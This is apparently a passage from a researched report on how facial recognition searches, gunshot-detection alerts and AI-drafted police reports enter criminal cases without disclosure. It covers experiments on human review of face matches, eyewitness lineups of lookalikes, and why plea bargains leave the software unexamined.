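An audit can examine only recorded searches. In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants in New York City, alleged in a letter to the inspector general that a unit in the Intelligence Division did not document its searches and that the fire department had run searches for the police. The inspectors included the letter, *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), in their 2026 report.

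The harassment case that a city judge dismissed in June 2025 supports the second allegation. NYPD policy allows searches only of arrest and parole photographs. But the pictures used to identify the defendant, a student named Zuhdi Ahmed, came from his high school formal, a school play and his graduation, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. The fire department ran the search, so even a complete log of NYPD searches would not have included it. The ruling describes an email exchange involving the police detective on the case, but emails are a much less dependable record than a log.

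Police can also try a tool informally. Documents described in the Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Is Using Controversial Facial Recognition Software* show that several NYPD commands used Clearview AI on cases, contrary to what the department had told a newspaper. A member of the Identity Theft Squad kept a list of "success stories". Legal Aid could not determine whether defence lawyers in those cases learned about the searches.

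### Official counts elsewhere

Detroit, where three misidentifications led to lawsuits, publishes the most regular figures. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the week of October 20 gives the number of requests, the crimes involved, the leads produced and the searches that broke policy. It lists no violations for the year to date, but the department decides what counts as a violation and does not report whether its leads were correct.

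The main federal counts of face recognition use come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2021 it found that 13 of the 14 agencies whose staff used face recognition systems owned by states, cities or companies did not fully track which systems they used. In 2023 it examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Six had usable data and reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022. They ran about 60,000 of these without requiring any training in face recognition. These counts are now dated, and the Justice Department's newer AI inventory doesn't update them because it lists systems rather than searches. For 2025 it shows nine "high-impact" uses at the FBI, and Biometric Update calls the public entries thin.

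The following table adds figures for three British forces from Biometric Update's article on Scottish police searches.

| Who searched | Period | Searches | Main limit of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYPD | 2025 | About 26,000 | Accounts disagree about which unit ran them |
| Detroit police | 2025 | 9 | No figures on whether leads were correct |
| Six US federal agencies | October 2019 to March 2022 | About 63,000 | Omits other agencies and unrecorded searches |
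| Metropolitan Police, London | 2023–24 | More than 31,000 | Covers one national database |
| Greater Manchester Police | 2023–24 | 5,290 | Covers one national database |
| South Wales Police | 2023–24 | 1,727 | Covers one national database |

New York has roughly 13 times as many residents as Detroit but ran nearly 2,900 times as many facial recognition searches. Differences in crime cannot explain a gap that large. Detroit tightened its rules, and its searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A police department can evidently decide how much it relies on the technology.

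New limits do little for people whom police have already identified. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that Milwaukee's police no longer use face recognition, but that cases involving it are still in the courts.

### What the Washington Post found in arrest reports

These counts don't show whether police told defendants about a search. The best source on that is The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Its reporters read arrest reports from the more than 1,000 investigations over four years that the ACLU brief mentions, and interviewed people who had been arrested. They found that hundreds of people were arrested after face recognition linked them to a crime, and that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants it had been used.

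Some officers left the software out by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", while others credited a witness or a police officer with the initial identification, according to the extract in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. The first phrase is vague but true, but crediting a witness is misleading because a prosecutor would reasonably assume that the witness had named someone without help. At least one police department, in Coral Springs, Florida, officially instructs officers not to reveal that they used face recognition.

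These records came only from departments that kept them and agreed to release them, so they can't be used to estimate a national rate. Prosecutors may also have later disclosed some searches that arrest reports omitted. The interviews make it less likely that prosecutors generally did so, but reporters can't have interviewed everyone.

In January 2025 the Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states, out of 23 departments with available records, had arrested people based on a facial recognition match alone, often against their own policies (*AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*). Police called an unverified result a "100% match" in one report and wrote in another that the software had "unquestionably" identified the suspect. *Arrested by AI*, the Post's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes police treating matches as evidence of guilt with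 little or no follow-up.

Fifteen of 23 is a proportion of departments, so a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that made fifty. An officer may also have checked an alibi without writing it down. Even so, the finding shows that this happened in many departments, not just among a few careless detectives. The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests at the time and considered them "probably a small sample of the problem", according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025).

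### Gunshot alerts

Officers usually check the scene after a gunshot detection alert, so records give some idea of how often the alerts were right. A June 2024 audit by the New York City Comptroller compared ShotSpotter alerts with what officers found. In the sampled months of 2022 and 2023, police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts.

June 2023 was typical. Officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, or 13%. They classified 47 alerts as unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were gunfire. An unconfirmed alert may still be correct, since someone can fire into the air, pick up the casings and leave. SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, has advertised 97% accuracy, counting an alert as correct unless a customer reports an error. The police records for June 2023 are consistent with any accuracy between 13% and 95%, depending on how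 many of the 771 unresolved alerts were gunfire.

Chicago's inspector general had found similar results in 2021. Police there responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. Officers documented a stop linked to a specific alert after about 2%. Some officers also cited the number of past alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or patting someone down, so an alert could contribute to the stop or pat-down of someone who had been nowhere near it. In December 2024, Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organisation, analysed nine years of NYPD data and found that police had confirmed roughly one alert in six.

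Gunshot detection software locates a noise by comparing when it reached each microphone. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to send an alert. If the employee sends one, police dispatch a patrol car. If the officer stops someone near the location, the police report may begin with the words "responding to gunshots".

That phrase presents the software's classification as fact and doesn't show whether a neighbour called the police or a microphone picked up a noise. A judge might view the stop differently if the officer were described as "responding to an automated alert of a kind that police confirm about one time in eight". In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster. It upheld the stop of a car leaving the scene, but relied on emergency calls and other circumstances as well as the alert.

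### How an AI-drafted police report is made

With AI-drafted reports, the software's words can go directly into the case file. The best-known product is Draft One, which the body-camera manufacturer Axon introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The officer's camera records an incident, and software transcribes the audio.
2. The officer selects the type of incident and its seriousness.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving marked gaps for details the officer should add.
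4. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and confirms having reviewed it.
5. The officer copies the text into the department's records system and submits the report.

The department keeps the recording and the final report. Axon's system also logs that an officer used the tool. But in a 2025 investigation, EFF found that the system did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said at a public event that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, nobody can tell which sentences the officer wrote, which the model wrote, and which the officer corrected. Some states have since passed laws on keeping drafts.

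Plausible errors in AI-drafted police reports are more dangerous than obvious ones, which are easy to catch. One obvious error appeared in Heber City, Utah, where a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept AI-drafted narratives. Its memo described a plausible error, in which an otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

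The main attraction for police is saving time. In *No Man's Hand*, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned AI assistance to patrol officers in a medium-sized police department and found that it did not significantly reduce the time they took to finish reports. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports, and a further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year reached the same result. The department was using an early version of the product, and newer models may do better. The trial measured speed, so it can't show whether the drafts were accurate or changed what prosecutors did.

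In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), Andrew Ferguson argues that an error in an AI-drafted police report can do most of its damage before the evidence rules apply. A police report is hearsay, and the federal rules generally prevent prosecutors from using an officer's written observations against a defendant at trial. The officer testifies instead, perhaps after rereading the report. But prosecutors and judges rely on the report long before trial, including in decisions about detention, and both sides use it to evaluate plea offers. In a minor case, it may be the only account of the incident that anyone reads.

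His argument is about how criminal procedure works and does not depend on AI making more mistakes than officers do. Officers misremember events and leave out things that reflect badly on them, and a draft based on a recording might include a remark that an officer would have omitted. The defence can also compare the report with the recording, whereas it cannot check a face search that was never disclosed. But the comparison takes hours, and a defendant in jail on a minor charge may get an offer to plead guilty and go home the same day.

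A model working from audio also has no access to what the officer saw or thought, and the recording cannot fill that gap. If the officer accepts the model's description of why a man seemed suspicious, the report may give the court a reason for the stop that the officer did not have at the time. The missing draft would be the best evidence that this had happened.

### Parallel construction

The records so far mostly concern police leaving a tool out of their reports. In parallel construction, investigators go further to hide a lead. They gather the same evidence again by ordinary means, then present those means to the court as how they first found it.

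The best-documented example comes from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose Special Operations Division passed on tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and telephone records. In 2013, the Reuters reporters John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke obtained documents in which agents were told to omit the division from reports and testimony and to recreate the information using "normal investigative techniques." A former agent said the division would tell agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain place. State police would then find an excuse to stop it and search it with a drug dog, and the court would hear about the traffic stop but not the tip.

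DEA officials defended the practice as a long-established and legal way to protect sources. The law partly supports them, because courts can admit evidence that police found through an independent source even if they had earlier found it illegally. But a traffic stop made only because of the tip is not an independent source, and a judge who doesn't know about the tip cannot ask whether the stop depended on it.

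Police have concealed surveillance devices in a similar way. Cell-site simulators imitate a phone mast to locate a particular phone, and the FBI made local police sign agreements not to disclose them. In 2015, a Baltimore detective testified that his department had used one about 4,300 times. Human Rights Watch collected further examples in *Dark Side* (2018), including cases where defence lawyers suspected a hidden source but could not prove it. Those suspicions may often be right, but they are inferences, because a well-executed parallel construction leaves a file that looks like that of an ordinary investigation.

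The Post documented officers who did not disclose face recognition searches, officers who credited a person with the software's identification, and a department that required silence about the searches. This does not show that police routinely arrange a second investigation to hide the first. A detective who puts the software's candidate in a lineup may be hiding the search, but may also be looking for corroboration before making an arrest, as policy requires. Thomas Hale's file would be the same in either case. The term "witness-washing" covers both, because it does not require a second investigation.

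### From searches to convictions

The NYPD's figures are not enough to estimate how many convictions depend on these tools. In 2019, the department reported that its Facial Identification Section had received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, or about one for every four requests. If the same proportion applied to 26,000 searches in 2025, police would have obtained around 6,600 possible matches that year. But the proportion may have changed as the software improved, and the department may now count searches differently.

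James O'Neill, then the department's commissioner, wrote in the New York Times in June 2019 that 7,024 requests in 2018 had produced 1,851 possible matches, which led to 998 arrests. These figures do not show how many of the arrests led to charges or guilty pleas. Linking police search logs to court records of pleas would require a common case number and a court file that mentions the search.

Even a complete set of linked records would not show whether police would have found a suspect without face recognition. Prosecutors in *Miles* said police would have found the defendant without it, and in some cases that must be true. To estimate how many convictions depended on a search, researchers would have to compare similar investigations with and without one. They cannot do this reliably while arrest reports omit searches, because some cases that appear to have had no search will have had one.

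## Whether a later human check corrects the software

Police and court records can't show how often a face search leads to the conviction of the wrong person, so the best evidence on whether people catch the software's mistakes comes from experiments. The main argument for leaving leads unregulated assumes that people do catch these mistakes. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, argues that critics are wrong to treat face recognition as a single point of failure, because its purpose is to support an ordinary investigation in which a human expert examines the results. Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association call that examination "arguably the most important" step.

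Thomas Hale's case had two human checks. The detective chose him from a candidate list of twenty faces, and the clerk chose him from a lineup of six. Garvie (2023), in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, compares the officer's task to the eyewitness's, since both pick a match from a set of photographs. Both must also judge a stranger's face, which people do badly.

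### Reviewing a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the kind of search that Australian passport staff used to detect fraud. The software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

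The 48 untrained participants answered correctly 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work did no better, at 48.1%, and those with more years in the job were no more accurate. Seven specialist examiners, who compared faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. The specialist group was small, and 18 seconds is probably too short for examiners to show their full ability, but the result suggests that specialists' checks are much more reliable than checks by people who merely do them often. Most of the federal searches the GAO counted came from agencies that required no training.

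The software in that experiment is now old, but newer algorithms can make the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Eden Clothier and colleagues in which people made more mistakes with a newer algorithm, whether or not the right person was on the list, because the wrong faces it listed were more convincing. Longer lists also led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones in a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues, who tested Australian government face examiners on lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. In the search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams, the list had 243 faces and the examiner chose the ninth.

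A larger recent experiment gives more support to human review. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked each of 801 untrained volunteers to compare twelve pairs of good-quality photographs. Nine of the pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that an algorithm would make only at a lenient setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21% of the false matches that it would still make at a much stricter setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs.

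People without any training caught about four in five of the hardest errors, but they also rejected a third of the true matches. A stricter setting makes errors rarer, but those that remain are harder for people to spot. The four algorithms were similarly accurate, yet at the strict setting, one algorithm's errors fooled people almost twice as often as another's. A police department that buys software on its test scores alone would not know how well its staff can check the results.

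### The influence of a displayed match

Those volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, but an analyst reviewing a candidate list knows that software selected every face on it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect of knowing an earlier decision, using 376 volunteers and twelve pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a label on each pair giving an earlier decision by a computer or a person. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces actually matched. Without a label, volunteers judged 19% of the pairs showing different people to be the same person. That rate was 25% when the label read "same person" and 17% when it read "different people".

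The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but did not make them worse at seeing how the faces differed. The supposed source of the label made no difference.

Police software may show a score or a candidate's criminal record instead of a conclusion. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people recruited online two stills from real investigations, each with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but were about equally likely to name each of the three as the culprit.

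In the other task, each candidate came with a random biographical detail. Of the participants who named someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, compared with 33% in an even split. This does not prove that a criminal record influences reviewers more than a score does, because the first task used white faces and the second used black ones. Most participants also failed an attention check. But a detective who looks up the faces on a candidate list will often see this kind of information, as Hale's detective did when he noticed the address.

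Human review can also make a good system's results worse. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated face recognition system, but still less accurately than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people normally find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. It is probably better to have the reviewer contribute something the algorithm lacks than to remove the reviewer. For example, Porcha Woodruff's pregnancy and tattoo would have cleared her faster than a closer look at her face.

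Stewart and Kukucka suggest that software hide scores and biographical details until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and that a second examiner judge the faces without knowing the first one's answer. In Woodruff's case, the second analyst reviewed a choice that the first had already made. They would also add people who could not have committed the crime to the candidate list, because an ordinary list resembles "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

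### Lineups that contain a lookalike

When a witness picks a filler from a photo lineup, someone police know is not the culprit, they know the witness is mistaken, but they have no such warning when the witness picks an innocent suspect.

The law professor Laura Moy argued in 2021 that face recognition makes this second mistake more likely, and Rouse builds on her argument. Unrelated people sometimes look extremely alike. A resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the witness, so the witness's choice is not independent confirmation.

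An eyewitness can provide a useful check on a false fingerprint match, but not on a false match from a face search, which selects people because they look like the person being sought. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Mayfield had no particular reason to look like the bomber, so a witness who had seen the bomber could have provided a useful check.

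The research that Rouse cites for the effect on witnesses comes from a 2020 review by Gary Wells and colleagues. The review describes a study in which researchers drew fillers from a large database, and the fillers looked so much like the suspect that witnesses identified the culprit less often. Moy is worried about a somewhat different problem, that an innocent suspect may resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains why the difference matters. A lineup can be fair even if everyone in it looks alike, as long as the suspect does not trigger a stronger feeling of recognition than the fillers.

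Argueta and colleagues tested Moy's concern directly with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight more by whether they showed him, repeating the task until the sorting was correct. After a one-minute break, the student viewed a six-photo lineup, one face at a time. Some lineups included the man. In others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar face an algorithm could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mug shots. The other five faces stayed the same.

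| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler (average for each of the five) | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man the student had studied | 54.9% | 2.9% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 mug shots | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 mug shots | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 mug shots | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

Increasing the database from 500 to 5,000 made almost no difference. With 24,000, students picked the innocent lookalike more than twice as often as with the smaller databases, and well over twice as often as they picked the average filler. The 20.2% figure comes from 104 lineups that used only six lookalikes, all black men, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. Police databases are much larger. The search in Williams's case covered about 49 million photographs, although many would have shown people of a different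 sex or race from the suspect. A larger database should produce closer lookalikes, but nobody has measured how much more often witnesses would pick them.

The paper also concludes that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence in a wrong choice was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest database, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and the middle was statistically significant. These averages also include students who picked fillers, who outnumbered those who picked the lookalike by two to one with the largest database.

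When the lineup included the man they had studied, students who picked someone were more confident, averaging 7.5, and almost four in five picked the right man. This fits with *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025), which compared real lineups run by Houston police with a laboratory study and found that high-confidence identifications of suspects were very reliable. That result is a fair reason not to dismiss eyewitnesses altogether. But it applies to lineups in general, and confidence is most likely to mislead when the suspect is a very close lookalike.

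Police could try to solve the problem by choosing fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, so that an innocent suspect would stand out less. But the filler study in the Wells review suggests that witnesses would also identify real culprits less often.

### How much a witness's choice adds

How much a lineup adds also depends on how often the search finds the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search's top candidate is the culprit in 45% of cases. Suppose also that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time, an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time.

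Out of 1,000 such cases, the suspect is guilty in 450 and innocent in 550. Witnesses pick 270 of the guilty suspects. If the innocent suspects are ordinary, witnesses pick about 27 of them, but if they are lookalikes, witnesses pick 165. The chance that a suspect is guilty once a witness has picked him is therefore:

- 270 ÷ (270 + 27.5), or about 91%, on the ordinary assumption;
- 270 ÷ (270 + 165), or about 62%, if every innocent suspect is a lookalike.

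In the second case, the lineup still raises the chance of guilt from 45% to 62%. But a judge who reads only that the victim picked the suspect would naturally assume the chance is closer to 91%.

The gap is smaller with the witness rates that Argueta and colleagues measured than with the invented ones. Starting again from a 45% chance of guilt, the chance after a pick is about 85% with lookalikes from the smallest database and 69% with lookalikes from the largest. The results also depend on the starting chance. Wixted and Mickes report an estimate that 65% of the Houston lineups contained an innocent suspect, leaving 35% with a guilty one. With the invented witness rates, starting from 35% instead of 45% lowers the two results to 87% and 52%.

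A second witness helps less when the suspect may be a lookalike. In the invented example, two ordinary lineup identifications would make guilt about 99% likely, but two identifications of a possible lookalike would bring it only to 77%. Even 77% is probably too high, because it assumes that the second witness is no more likely to be fooled once the first has been, and a face that confuses one witness will probably confuse another. Francisco Arteaga's case had two such witnesses, the shop employee and the manager.

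### Whether more accurate software solves the problem

The strength of the lookalike argument depends heavily on how often the software finds the right person. Algorithms have improved a great deal. White and colleagues report that in tests published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2014, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mug shots and placed the right person among the top ten results for 80% to 97% of the people sought. According to Edakoth and colleagues, modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers, at least on images typical of government uses such as identity checks.

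If better software raised the chance that the top candidate is the culprit from 45% to 95%, a suspect picked by a witness would be guilty about 97% of the time, even if every innocent candidate were a lookalike.

But NIST's 2014 figures describe searches for people who were in the database, and a robber may not be in it. Suppose an algorithm always ranks the culprit first when he is there, but he is there only 45% of the time. The top candidate will then be the culprit in 45% of cases, as at the start of the worked example. So the 62% result is possible even with a flawless algorithm.

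A well-run system can reduce this problem by returning no candidates when the best score falls below a threshold. In 2019, the NYPD reported about one possible match for every four requests, which suggests that its software and staff rejected many results. But police can set the threshold low enough to fill the candidate list every time.

Larger databases also produce more false matches. At an error rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 49. Police would need a stricter setting to reduce that number, but the errors that remain are the ones reviewers find hardest to catch. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that current benchmarks reveal little about this loss of accuracy at scale. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites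 studies that found higher rates of false matches for black people, women and some age groups.

The most useful number would be how often the candidate police decide to pursue is the culprit. None of the police records described earlier provides it, so it is hard to say whether 45% or 95% is closer to the truth. The rate probably varies a lot, because a clear photograph of a man with several previous arrests is a much easier case than Hale's hooded robber.

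### Which corroboration is independent of the search

A stronger reply to Moy and Rouse is that police can check a match against facts unrelated to faces. Corroboration is independent of the search if an innocent person's resemblance to the culprit does not make police more likely to find it.

| Corroboration | Independent of the search? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second face search, or an officer comparing the photographs | No | Both rely on the same resemblance |
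| A lineup identification by a stranger | No | The witness may confuse the same two faces |
| Recognition by a relative or close friend | Partly | People recognise familiar faces far better, but the image may be poor or police may suggest a name |
| The suspect's address or criminal record | Only if police did not use it to choose the candidate | A long list may include someone who fits by chance |
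| The suspect's phone location during the crime | Yes | Looking like the culprit does not put a phone at the scene |
| Fingerprints, DNA or stolen property | Yes | Looking like the culprit does not produce any of these |

Independent evidence can be much more informative than a lineup. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guilty suspect's phone is near the scene 80% of the time and an innocent suspect's 10% of the time. Finding the phone there raises the chance of guilt from 45% to 87%, before any witness sees a photograph. If a witness then picks the suspect from a lineup, the chance rises to about 93%, even with the lookalike rate.

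Independent evidence can still prove little. Hale lives a mile from the shop, and his phone might appear to be near it while he was at home. If an innocent man in his position had a 70% chance of appearing near the shop, the phone data would raise the chance of guilt only from 45% to 48%.

The suspect's address is even weaker evidence than it looks, because the detective used it to choose him. If each of the twenty people on the candidate list had a 5% chance of living within a mile of the shop, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did, even if the robber was not on the list. A detective who picks the nearest candidate and then cites the short distance as confirmation is partly counting his own choice as evidence.

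The order of these checks matters. The review by Wells and colleagues recommended that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting them in a lineup, and Indiana now has a similar law for face recognition. Finding independent evidence first keeps many innocent lookalikes away from witnesses. Witnesses' memories are malleable, so a mistaken choice is hard to undo. Police also have to report the checks that point away from a suspect. Robert Dillon alleges that they failed to do this with the licence plate search in his case.

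### Applying the experiments to real investigations

The experiments differ from police work in some ways that make the task easier and in others that make errors more likely. Edakoth and colleagues used clear, front-facing photographs, and both people and algorithms do worse on poor ones. The Notre Dame students spent up to five minutes learning a face and saw the lineup almost immediately, whereas a clerk robbed at knifepoint may see the robber for a few seconds and view the lineup days later. But nobody's liberty depended on the students' answers, and a trained examiner with unlimited time should do better than an untrained volunteer. In the passport experiment, the right person appeared on half of the lists, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for police searches.

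A more basic limitation is that each experiment tests only one check, while a real case has several. Multiplying their error rates gives the combined rate only if the checks fail independently. On that assumption, if reviewers accept 21% of false matches and witnesses pick 20% of innocent lookalikes, about 4% of the software's mistakes would get past both.

That calculation treats the two checks as unrelated, but both depend on resemblance. Reviewers will tend to reject the less convincing lookalikes, so those who reach a lineup will look most like the culprit, and witnesses may pick them much more than 20% of the time. If the rates from these two experiments applied to the same faces, the share of mistakes that got past both checks could be from 4% to 20%. Argueta and colleagues put the algorithm's top result into the lineup without a human reviewer. Repeating their experiment with faces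 that reviewers had approved would narrow that range.

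## What defence lawyers report, and what happens when a case ends in a plea

Few defendants reach a trial, where a jury could weigh the witness's identification and a judge could rule on the software. In the year to September 2024, federal courts convicted 69,405 defendants, of whom 67,902 (97.8%) had pleaded guilty, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Method of Disposition*. Courts also dismissed the charges against 5,059 people and acquitted 220, so about 91% of all defendants pleaded guilty. News reports sometimes confuse the share of convictions with the share of all cases. For instance, Connecticut Public's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023) says that 98% of federal cases end in a plea bargain.

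The guilty plea rate varies with the crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* gives an overall rate of 97.7% for the 66,662 federal cases reported to the Commission in fiscal 2025. Immigration cases raise that rate, because they made up 25,119 of the total and only 75 of them went to trial. Without them, it would be between 96% and 97%. The Commission reports a rate of 94.6% for robbery, the kind of charge Thomas Hale faces, and 74.8% for murder.

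State figures are less complete but similar. North Carolina recorded 26,079 felony convictions in fiscal 2024, of which 498 followed a jury trial and 8 a trial before a judge alone, according to NC Criminal Law's *Highlights from the 2024 Sentencing Commission Statistical Report* (2025). Pleas therefore produced about 98% of them. Nationally, the National Center for State Courts' *2023 State-of-the-States Survey of Jury Improvement Efforts* (2023) puts jury trials at 2% of felony cases and 1% of misdemeanours. Route Fifty's *Plea Bargaining Needs to be More Transparent, Report Argues* (2020) cites an older plea rate of 97% for large urban state courts, taken from a Vera Institute review.

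*Criminal Misdemeanor Dispositions* (2026) describes a study by Cynthia Alkon and colleagues of almost a million New York misdemeanour cases. Dismissals, as well as pleas, were common, and dismissal rates varied widely across the state. A dismissal spares the defendant a conviction but, like a plea, leaves the software unexamined.

A reliability test that applies only at trial would directly cover about 2% of felony convictions in North Carolina. It could influence some of the others, because lawyers bargain with the trial in mind. If both sides expect a judge to exclude a shaky DNA result, the prosecutor will probably make a better offer. But this can happen only if the prosecution would need the result at trial and the defence lawyer knows that software produced it.

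### What public defenders said about finding the software

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, asked public defenders how often they get that far. They interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023: 13 public defenders, and four scientists, technologists and lawyers who help defenders with technology. They recruited participants through a mailing list of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and through contacts. Most interviews lasted about an hour and focused on one to three tools the participant knew well, usually face recognition or probabilistic genotyping software, which interprets mixed DNA samples.

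Five participants believed that police were deliberately hiding their use of face recognition. One said police arranged the file so that the defence could not see how they "got from no suspect to suspect". Another said police would mention only an eyewitness identification.

Defence lawyers may not notice that a laboratory used DNA software, even when they have its report. A traditional DNA report might give a one in 5 billion chance that a randomly chosen person would match the sample. Genotyping software compares two explanations, so its report might describe the results as 5 billion times more probable if the defendant contributed to the mixture than if he did not. A lawyer who does not know the difference could read the second statement as ordinary DNA evidence and never ask about the software. One local laboratory's reports did not seem to mention that it had adopted such software, and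 a defender found out only because an outside expert had heard a rumour.

Defenders who knew about a tool often still could not examine it fully. One participant described police who had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 results from a face search. Another asked a software company for its bug reports and found that none existed. One company made experts sign agreements that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. Defenders could ask the laboratory to rerun the software on a different theory of who had contributed DNA, but several suspected that the laboratory would tell the prosecutor and so reveal their strategy.

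Several defenders had clients whom they thought police had arrested largely because of face recognition. The prosecution called the search investigative and did not plan to introduce it as evidence, so the admissibility rules gave the defenders no basis for requesting a hearing on its reliability. One had tried to persuade judges to hold such hearings anyway and said most had refused. Jin and Salehi recommend that policies whose scope depends on the term "evidence" take account of software that strongly influences a case without becoming evidence.

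### Experts, withdrawn evidence and better offers

Every public defender in the study said an expert witness was crucial to convincing a judge or jury that a result might be wrong. Many people who understand the software work for the companies that sell it or for government laboratories, which makes them awkward witnesses for the defence. The few independent experts get too many requests. In one defender's area, the court pays experts only after the case ends, so the lawyer must find one willing to wait. Some offices employ their own specialists, and one participant called the difference "night and day", but most offices cannot afford them. A lawyer may also see the word DNA, assume the case is strong and advise a plea without consulting anyone.

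Some defenders got close to a serious challenge, usually after a judge had granted them a hearing or access to important information. Participants said that often the prosecution or the company then withdrew the software's result, or the prosecutor offered a better deal. A lawyer has to put the current client first, so defenders accepted these outcomes and sometimes aimed for them. Several had mixed feelings, because the software went unexamined and they had learned nothing that would help the next client.

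Prosecutors have the most reason to offer a plea deal when the defence is best prepared, and a case that ends in a plea rarely produces a ruling that other lawyers can cite. This may partly explain why appeals courts have considered so few of these tools.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Jin and Salehi did not sample randomly, and they warn against treating their participants as representative of defenders nationwide. Lawyers who volunteer to discuss forensic software probably know more about it than most of their colleagues, so the average lawyer may miss even more. But lawyers also tend to remember the cases that frustrated them. Client confidentiality kept some participants from giving details, so the researchers sometimes discussed hypothetical cases with them instead.

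Defence lawyers also cannot know why a prosecutor withdrew a result. It may have been unreliable, or the prosecutor may have had enough other proof and decided that a long hearing was not worth the trouble. The study did not include prosecutors, judges, police or software companies, who might describe the same events differently. The views of these groups can differ widely. In the Federal Judicial Center's 2011 survey on Rule 16, judges divided almost evenly over amending the rule to widen disclosure, while defence lawyers overwhelmingly wanted the change. That survey did not cover software, and the interviews with defenders ended before the ruling in *Miles* and the arrival of AI-drafted reports.

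### How disclosure changes the value of an offer

A prosecutor offers a man three years in prison if he pleads guilty. If he goes to trial and loses, he will get ten. His lawyer thinks there is a 60% chance that a jury would convict him, so his expected sentence at trial is six years (60% of ten), and the offer looks good.

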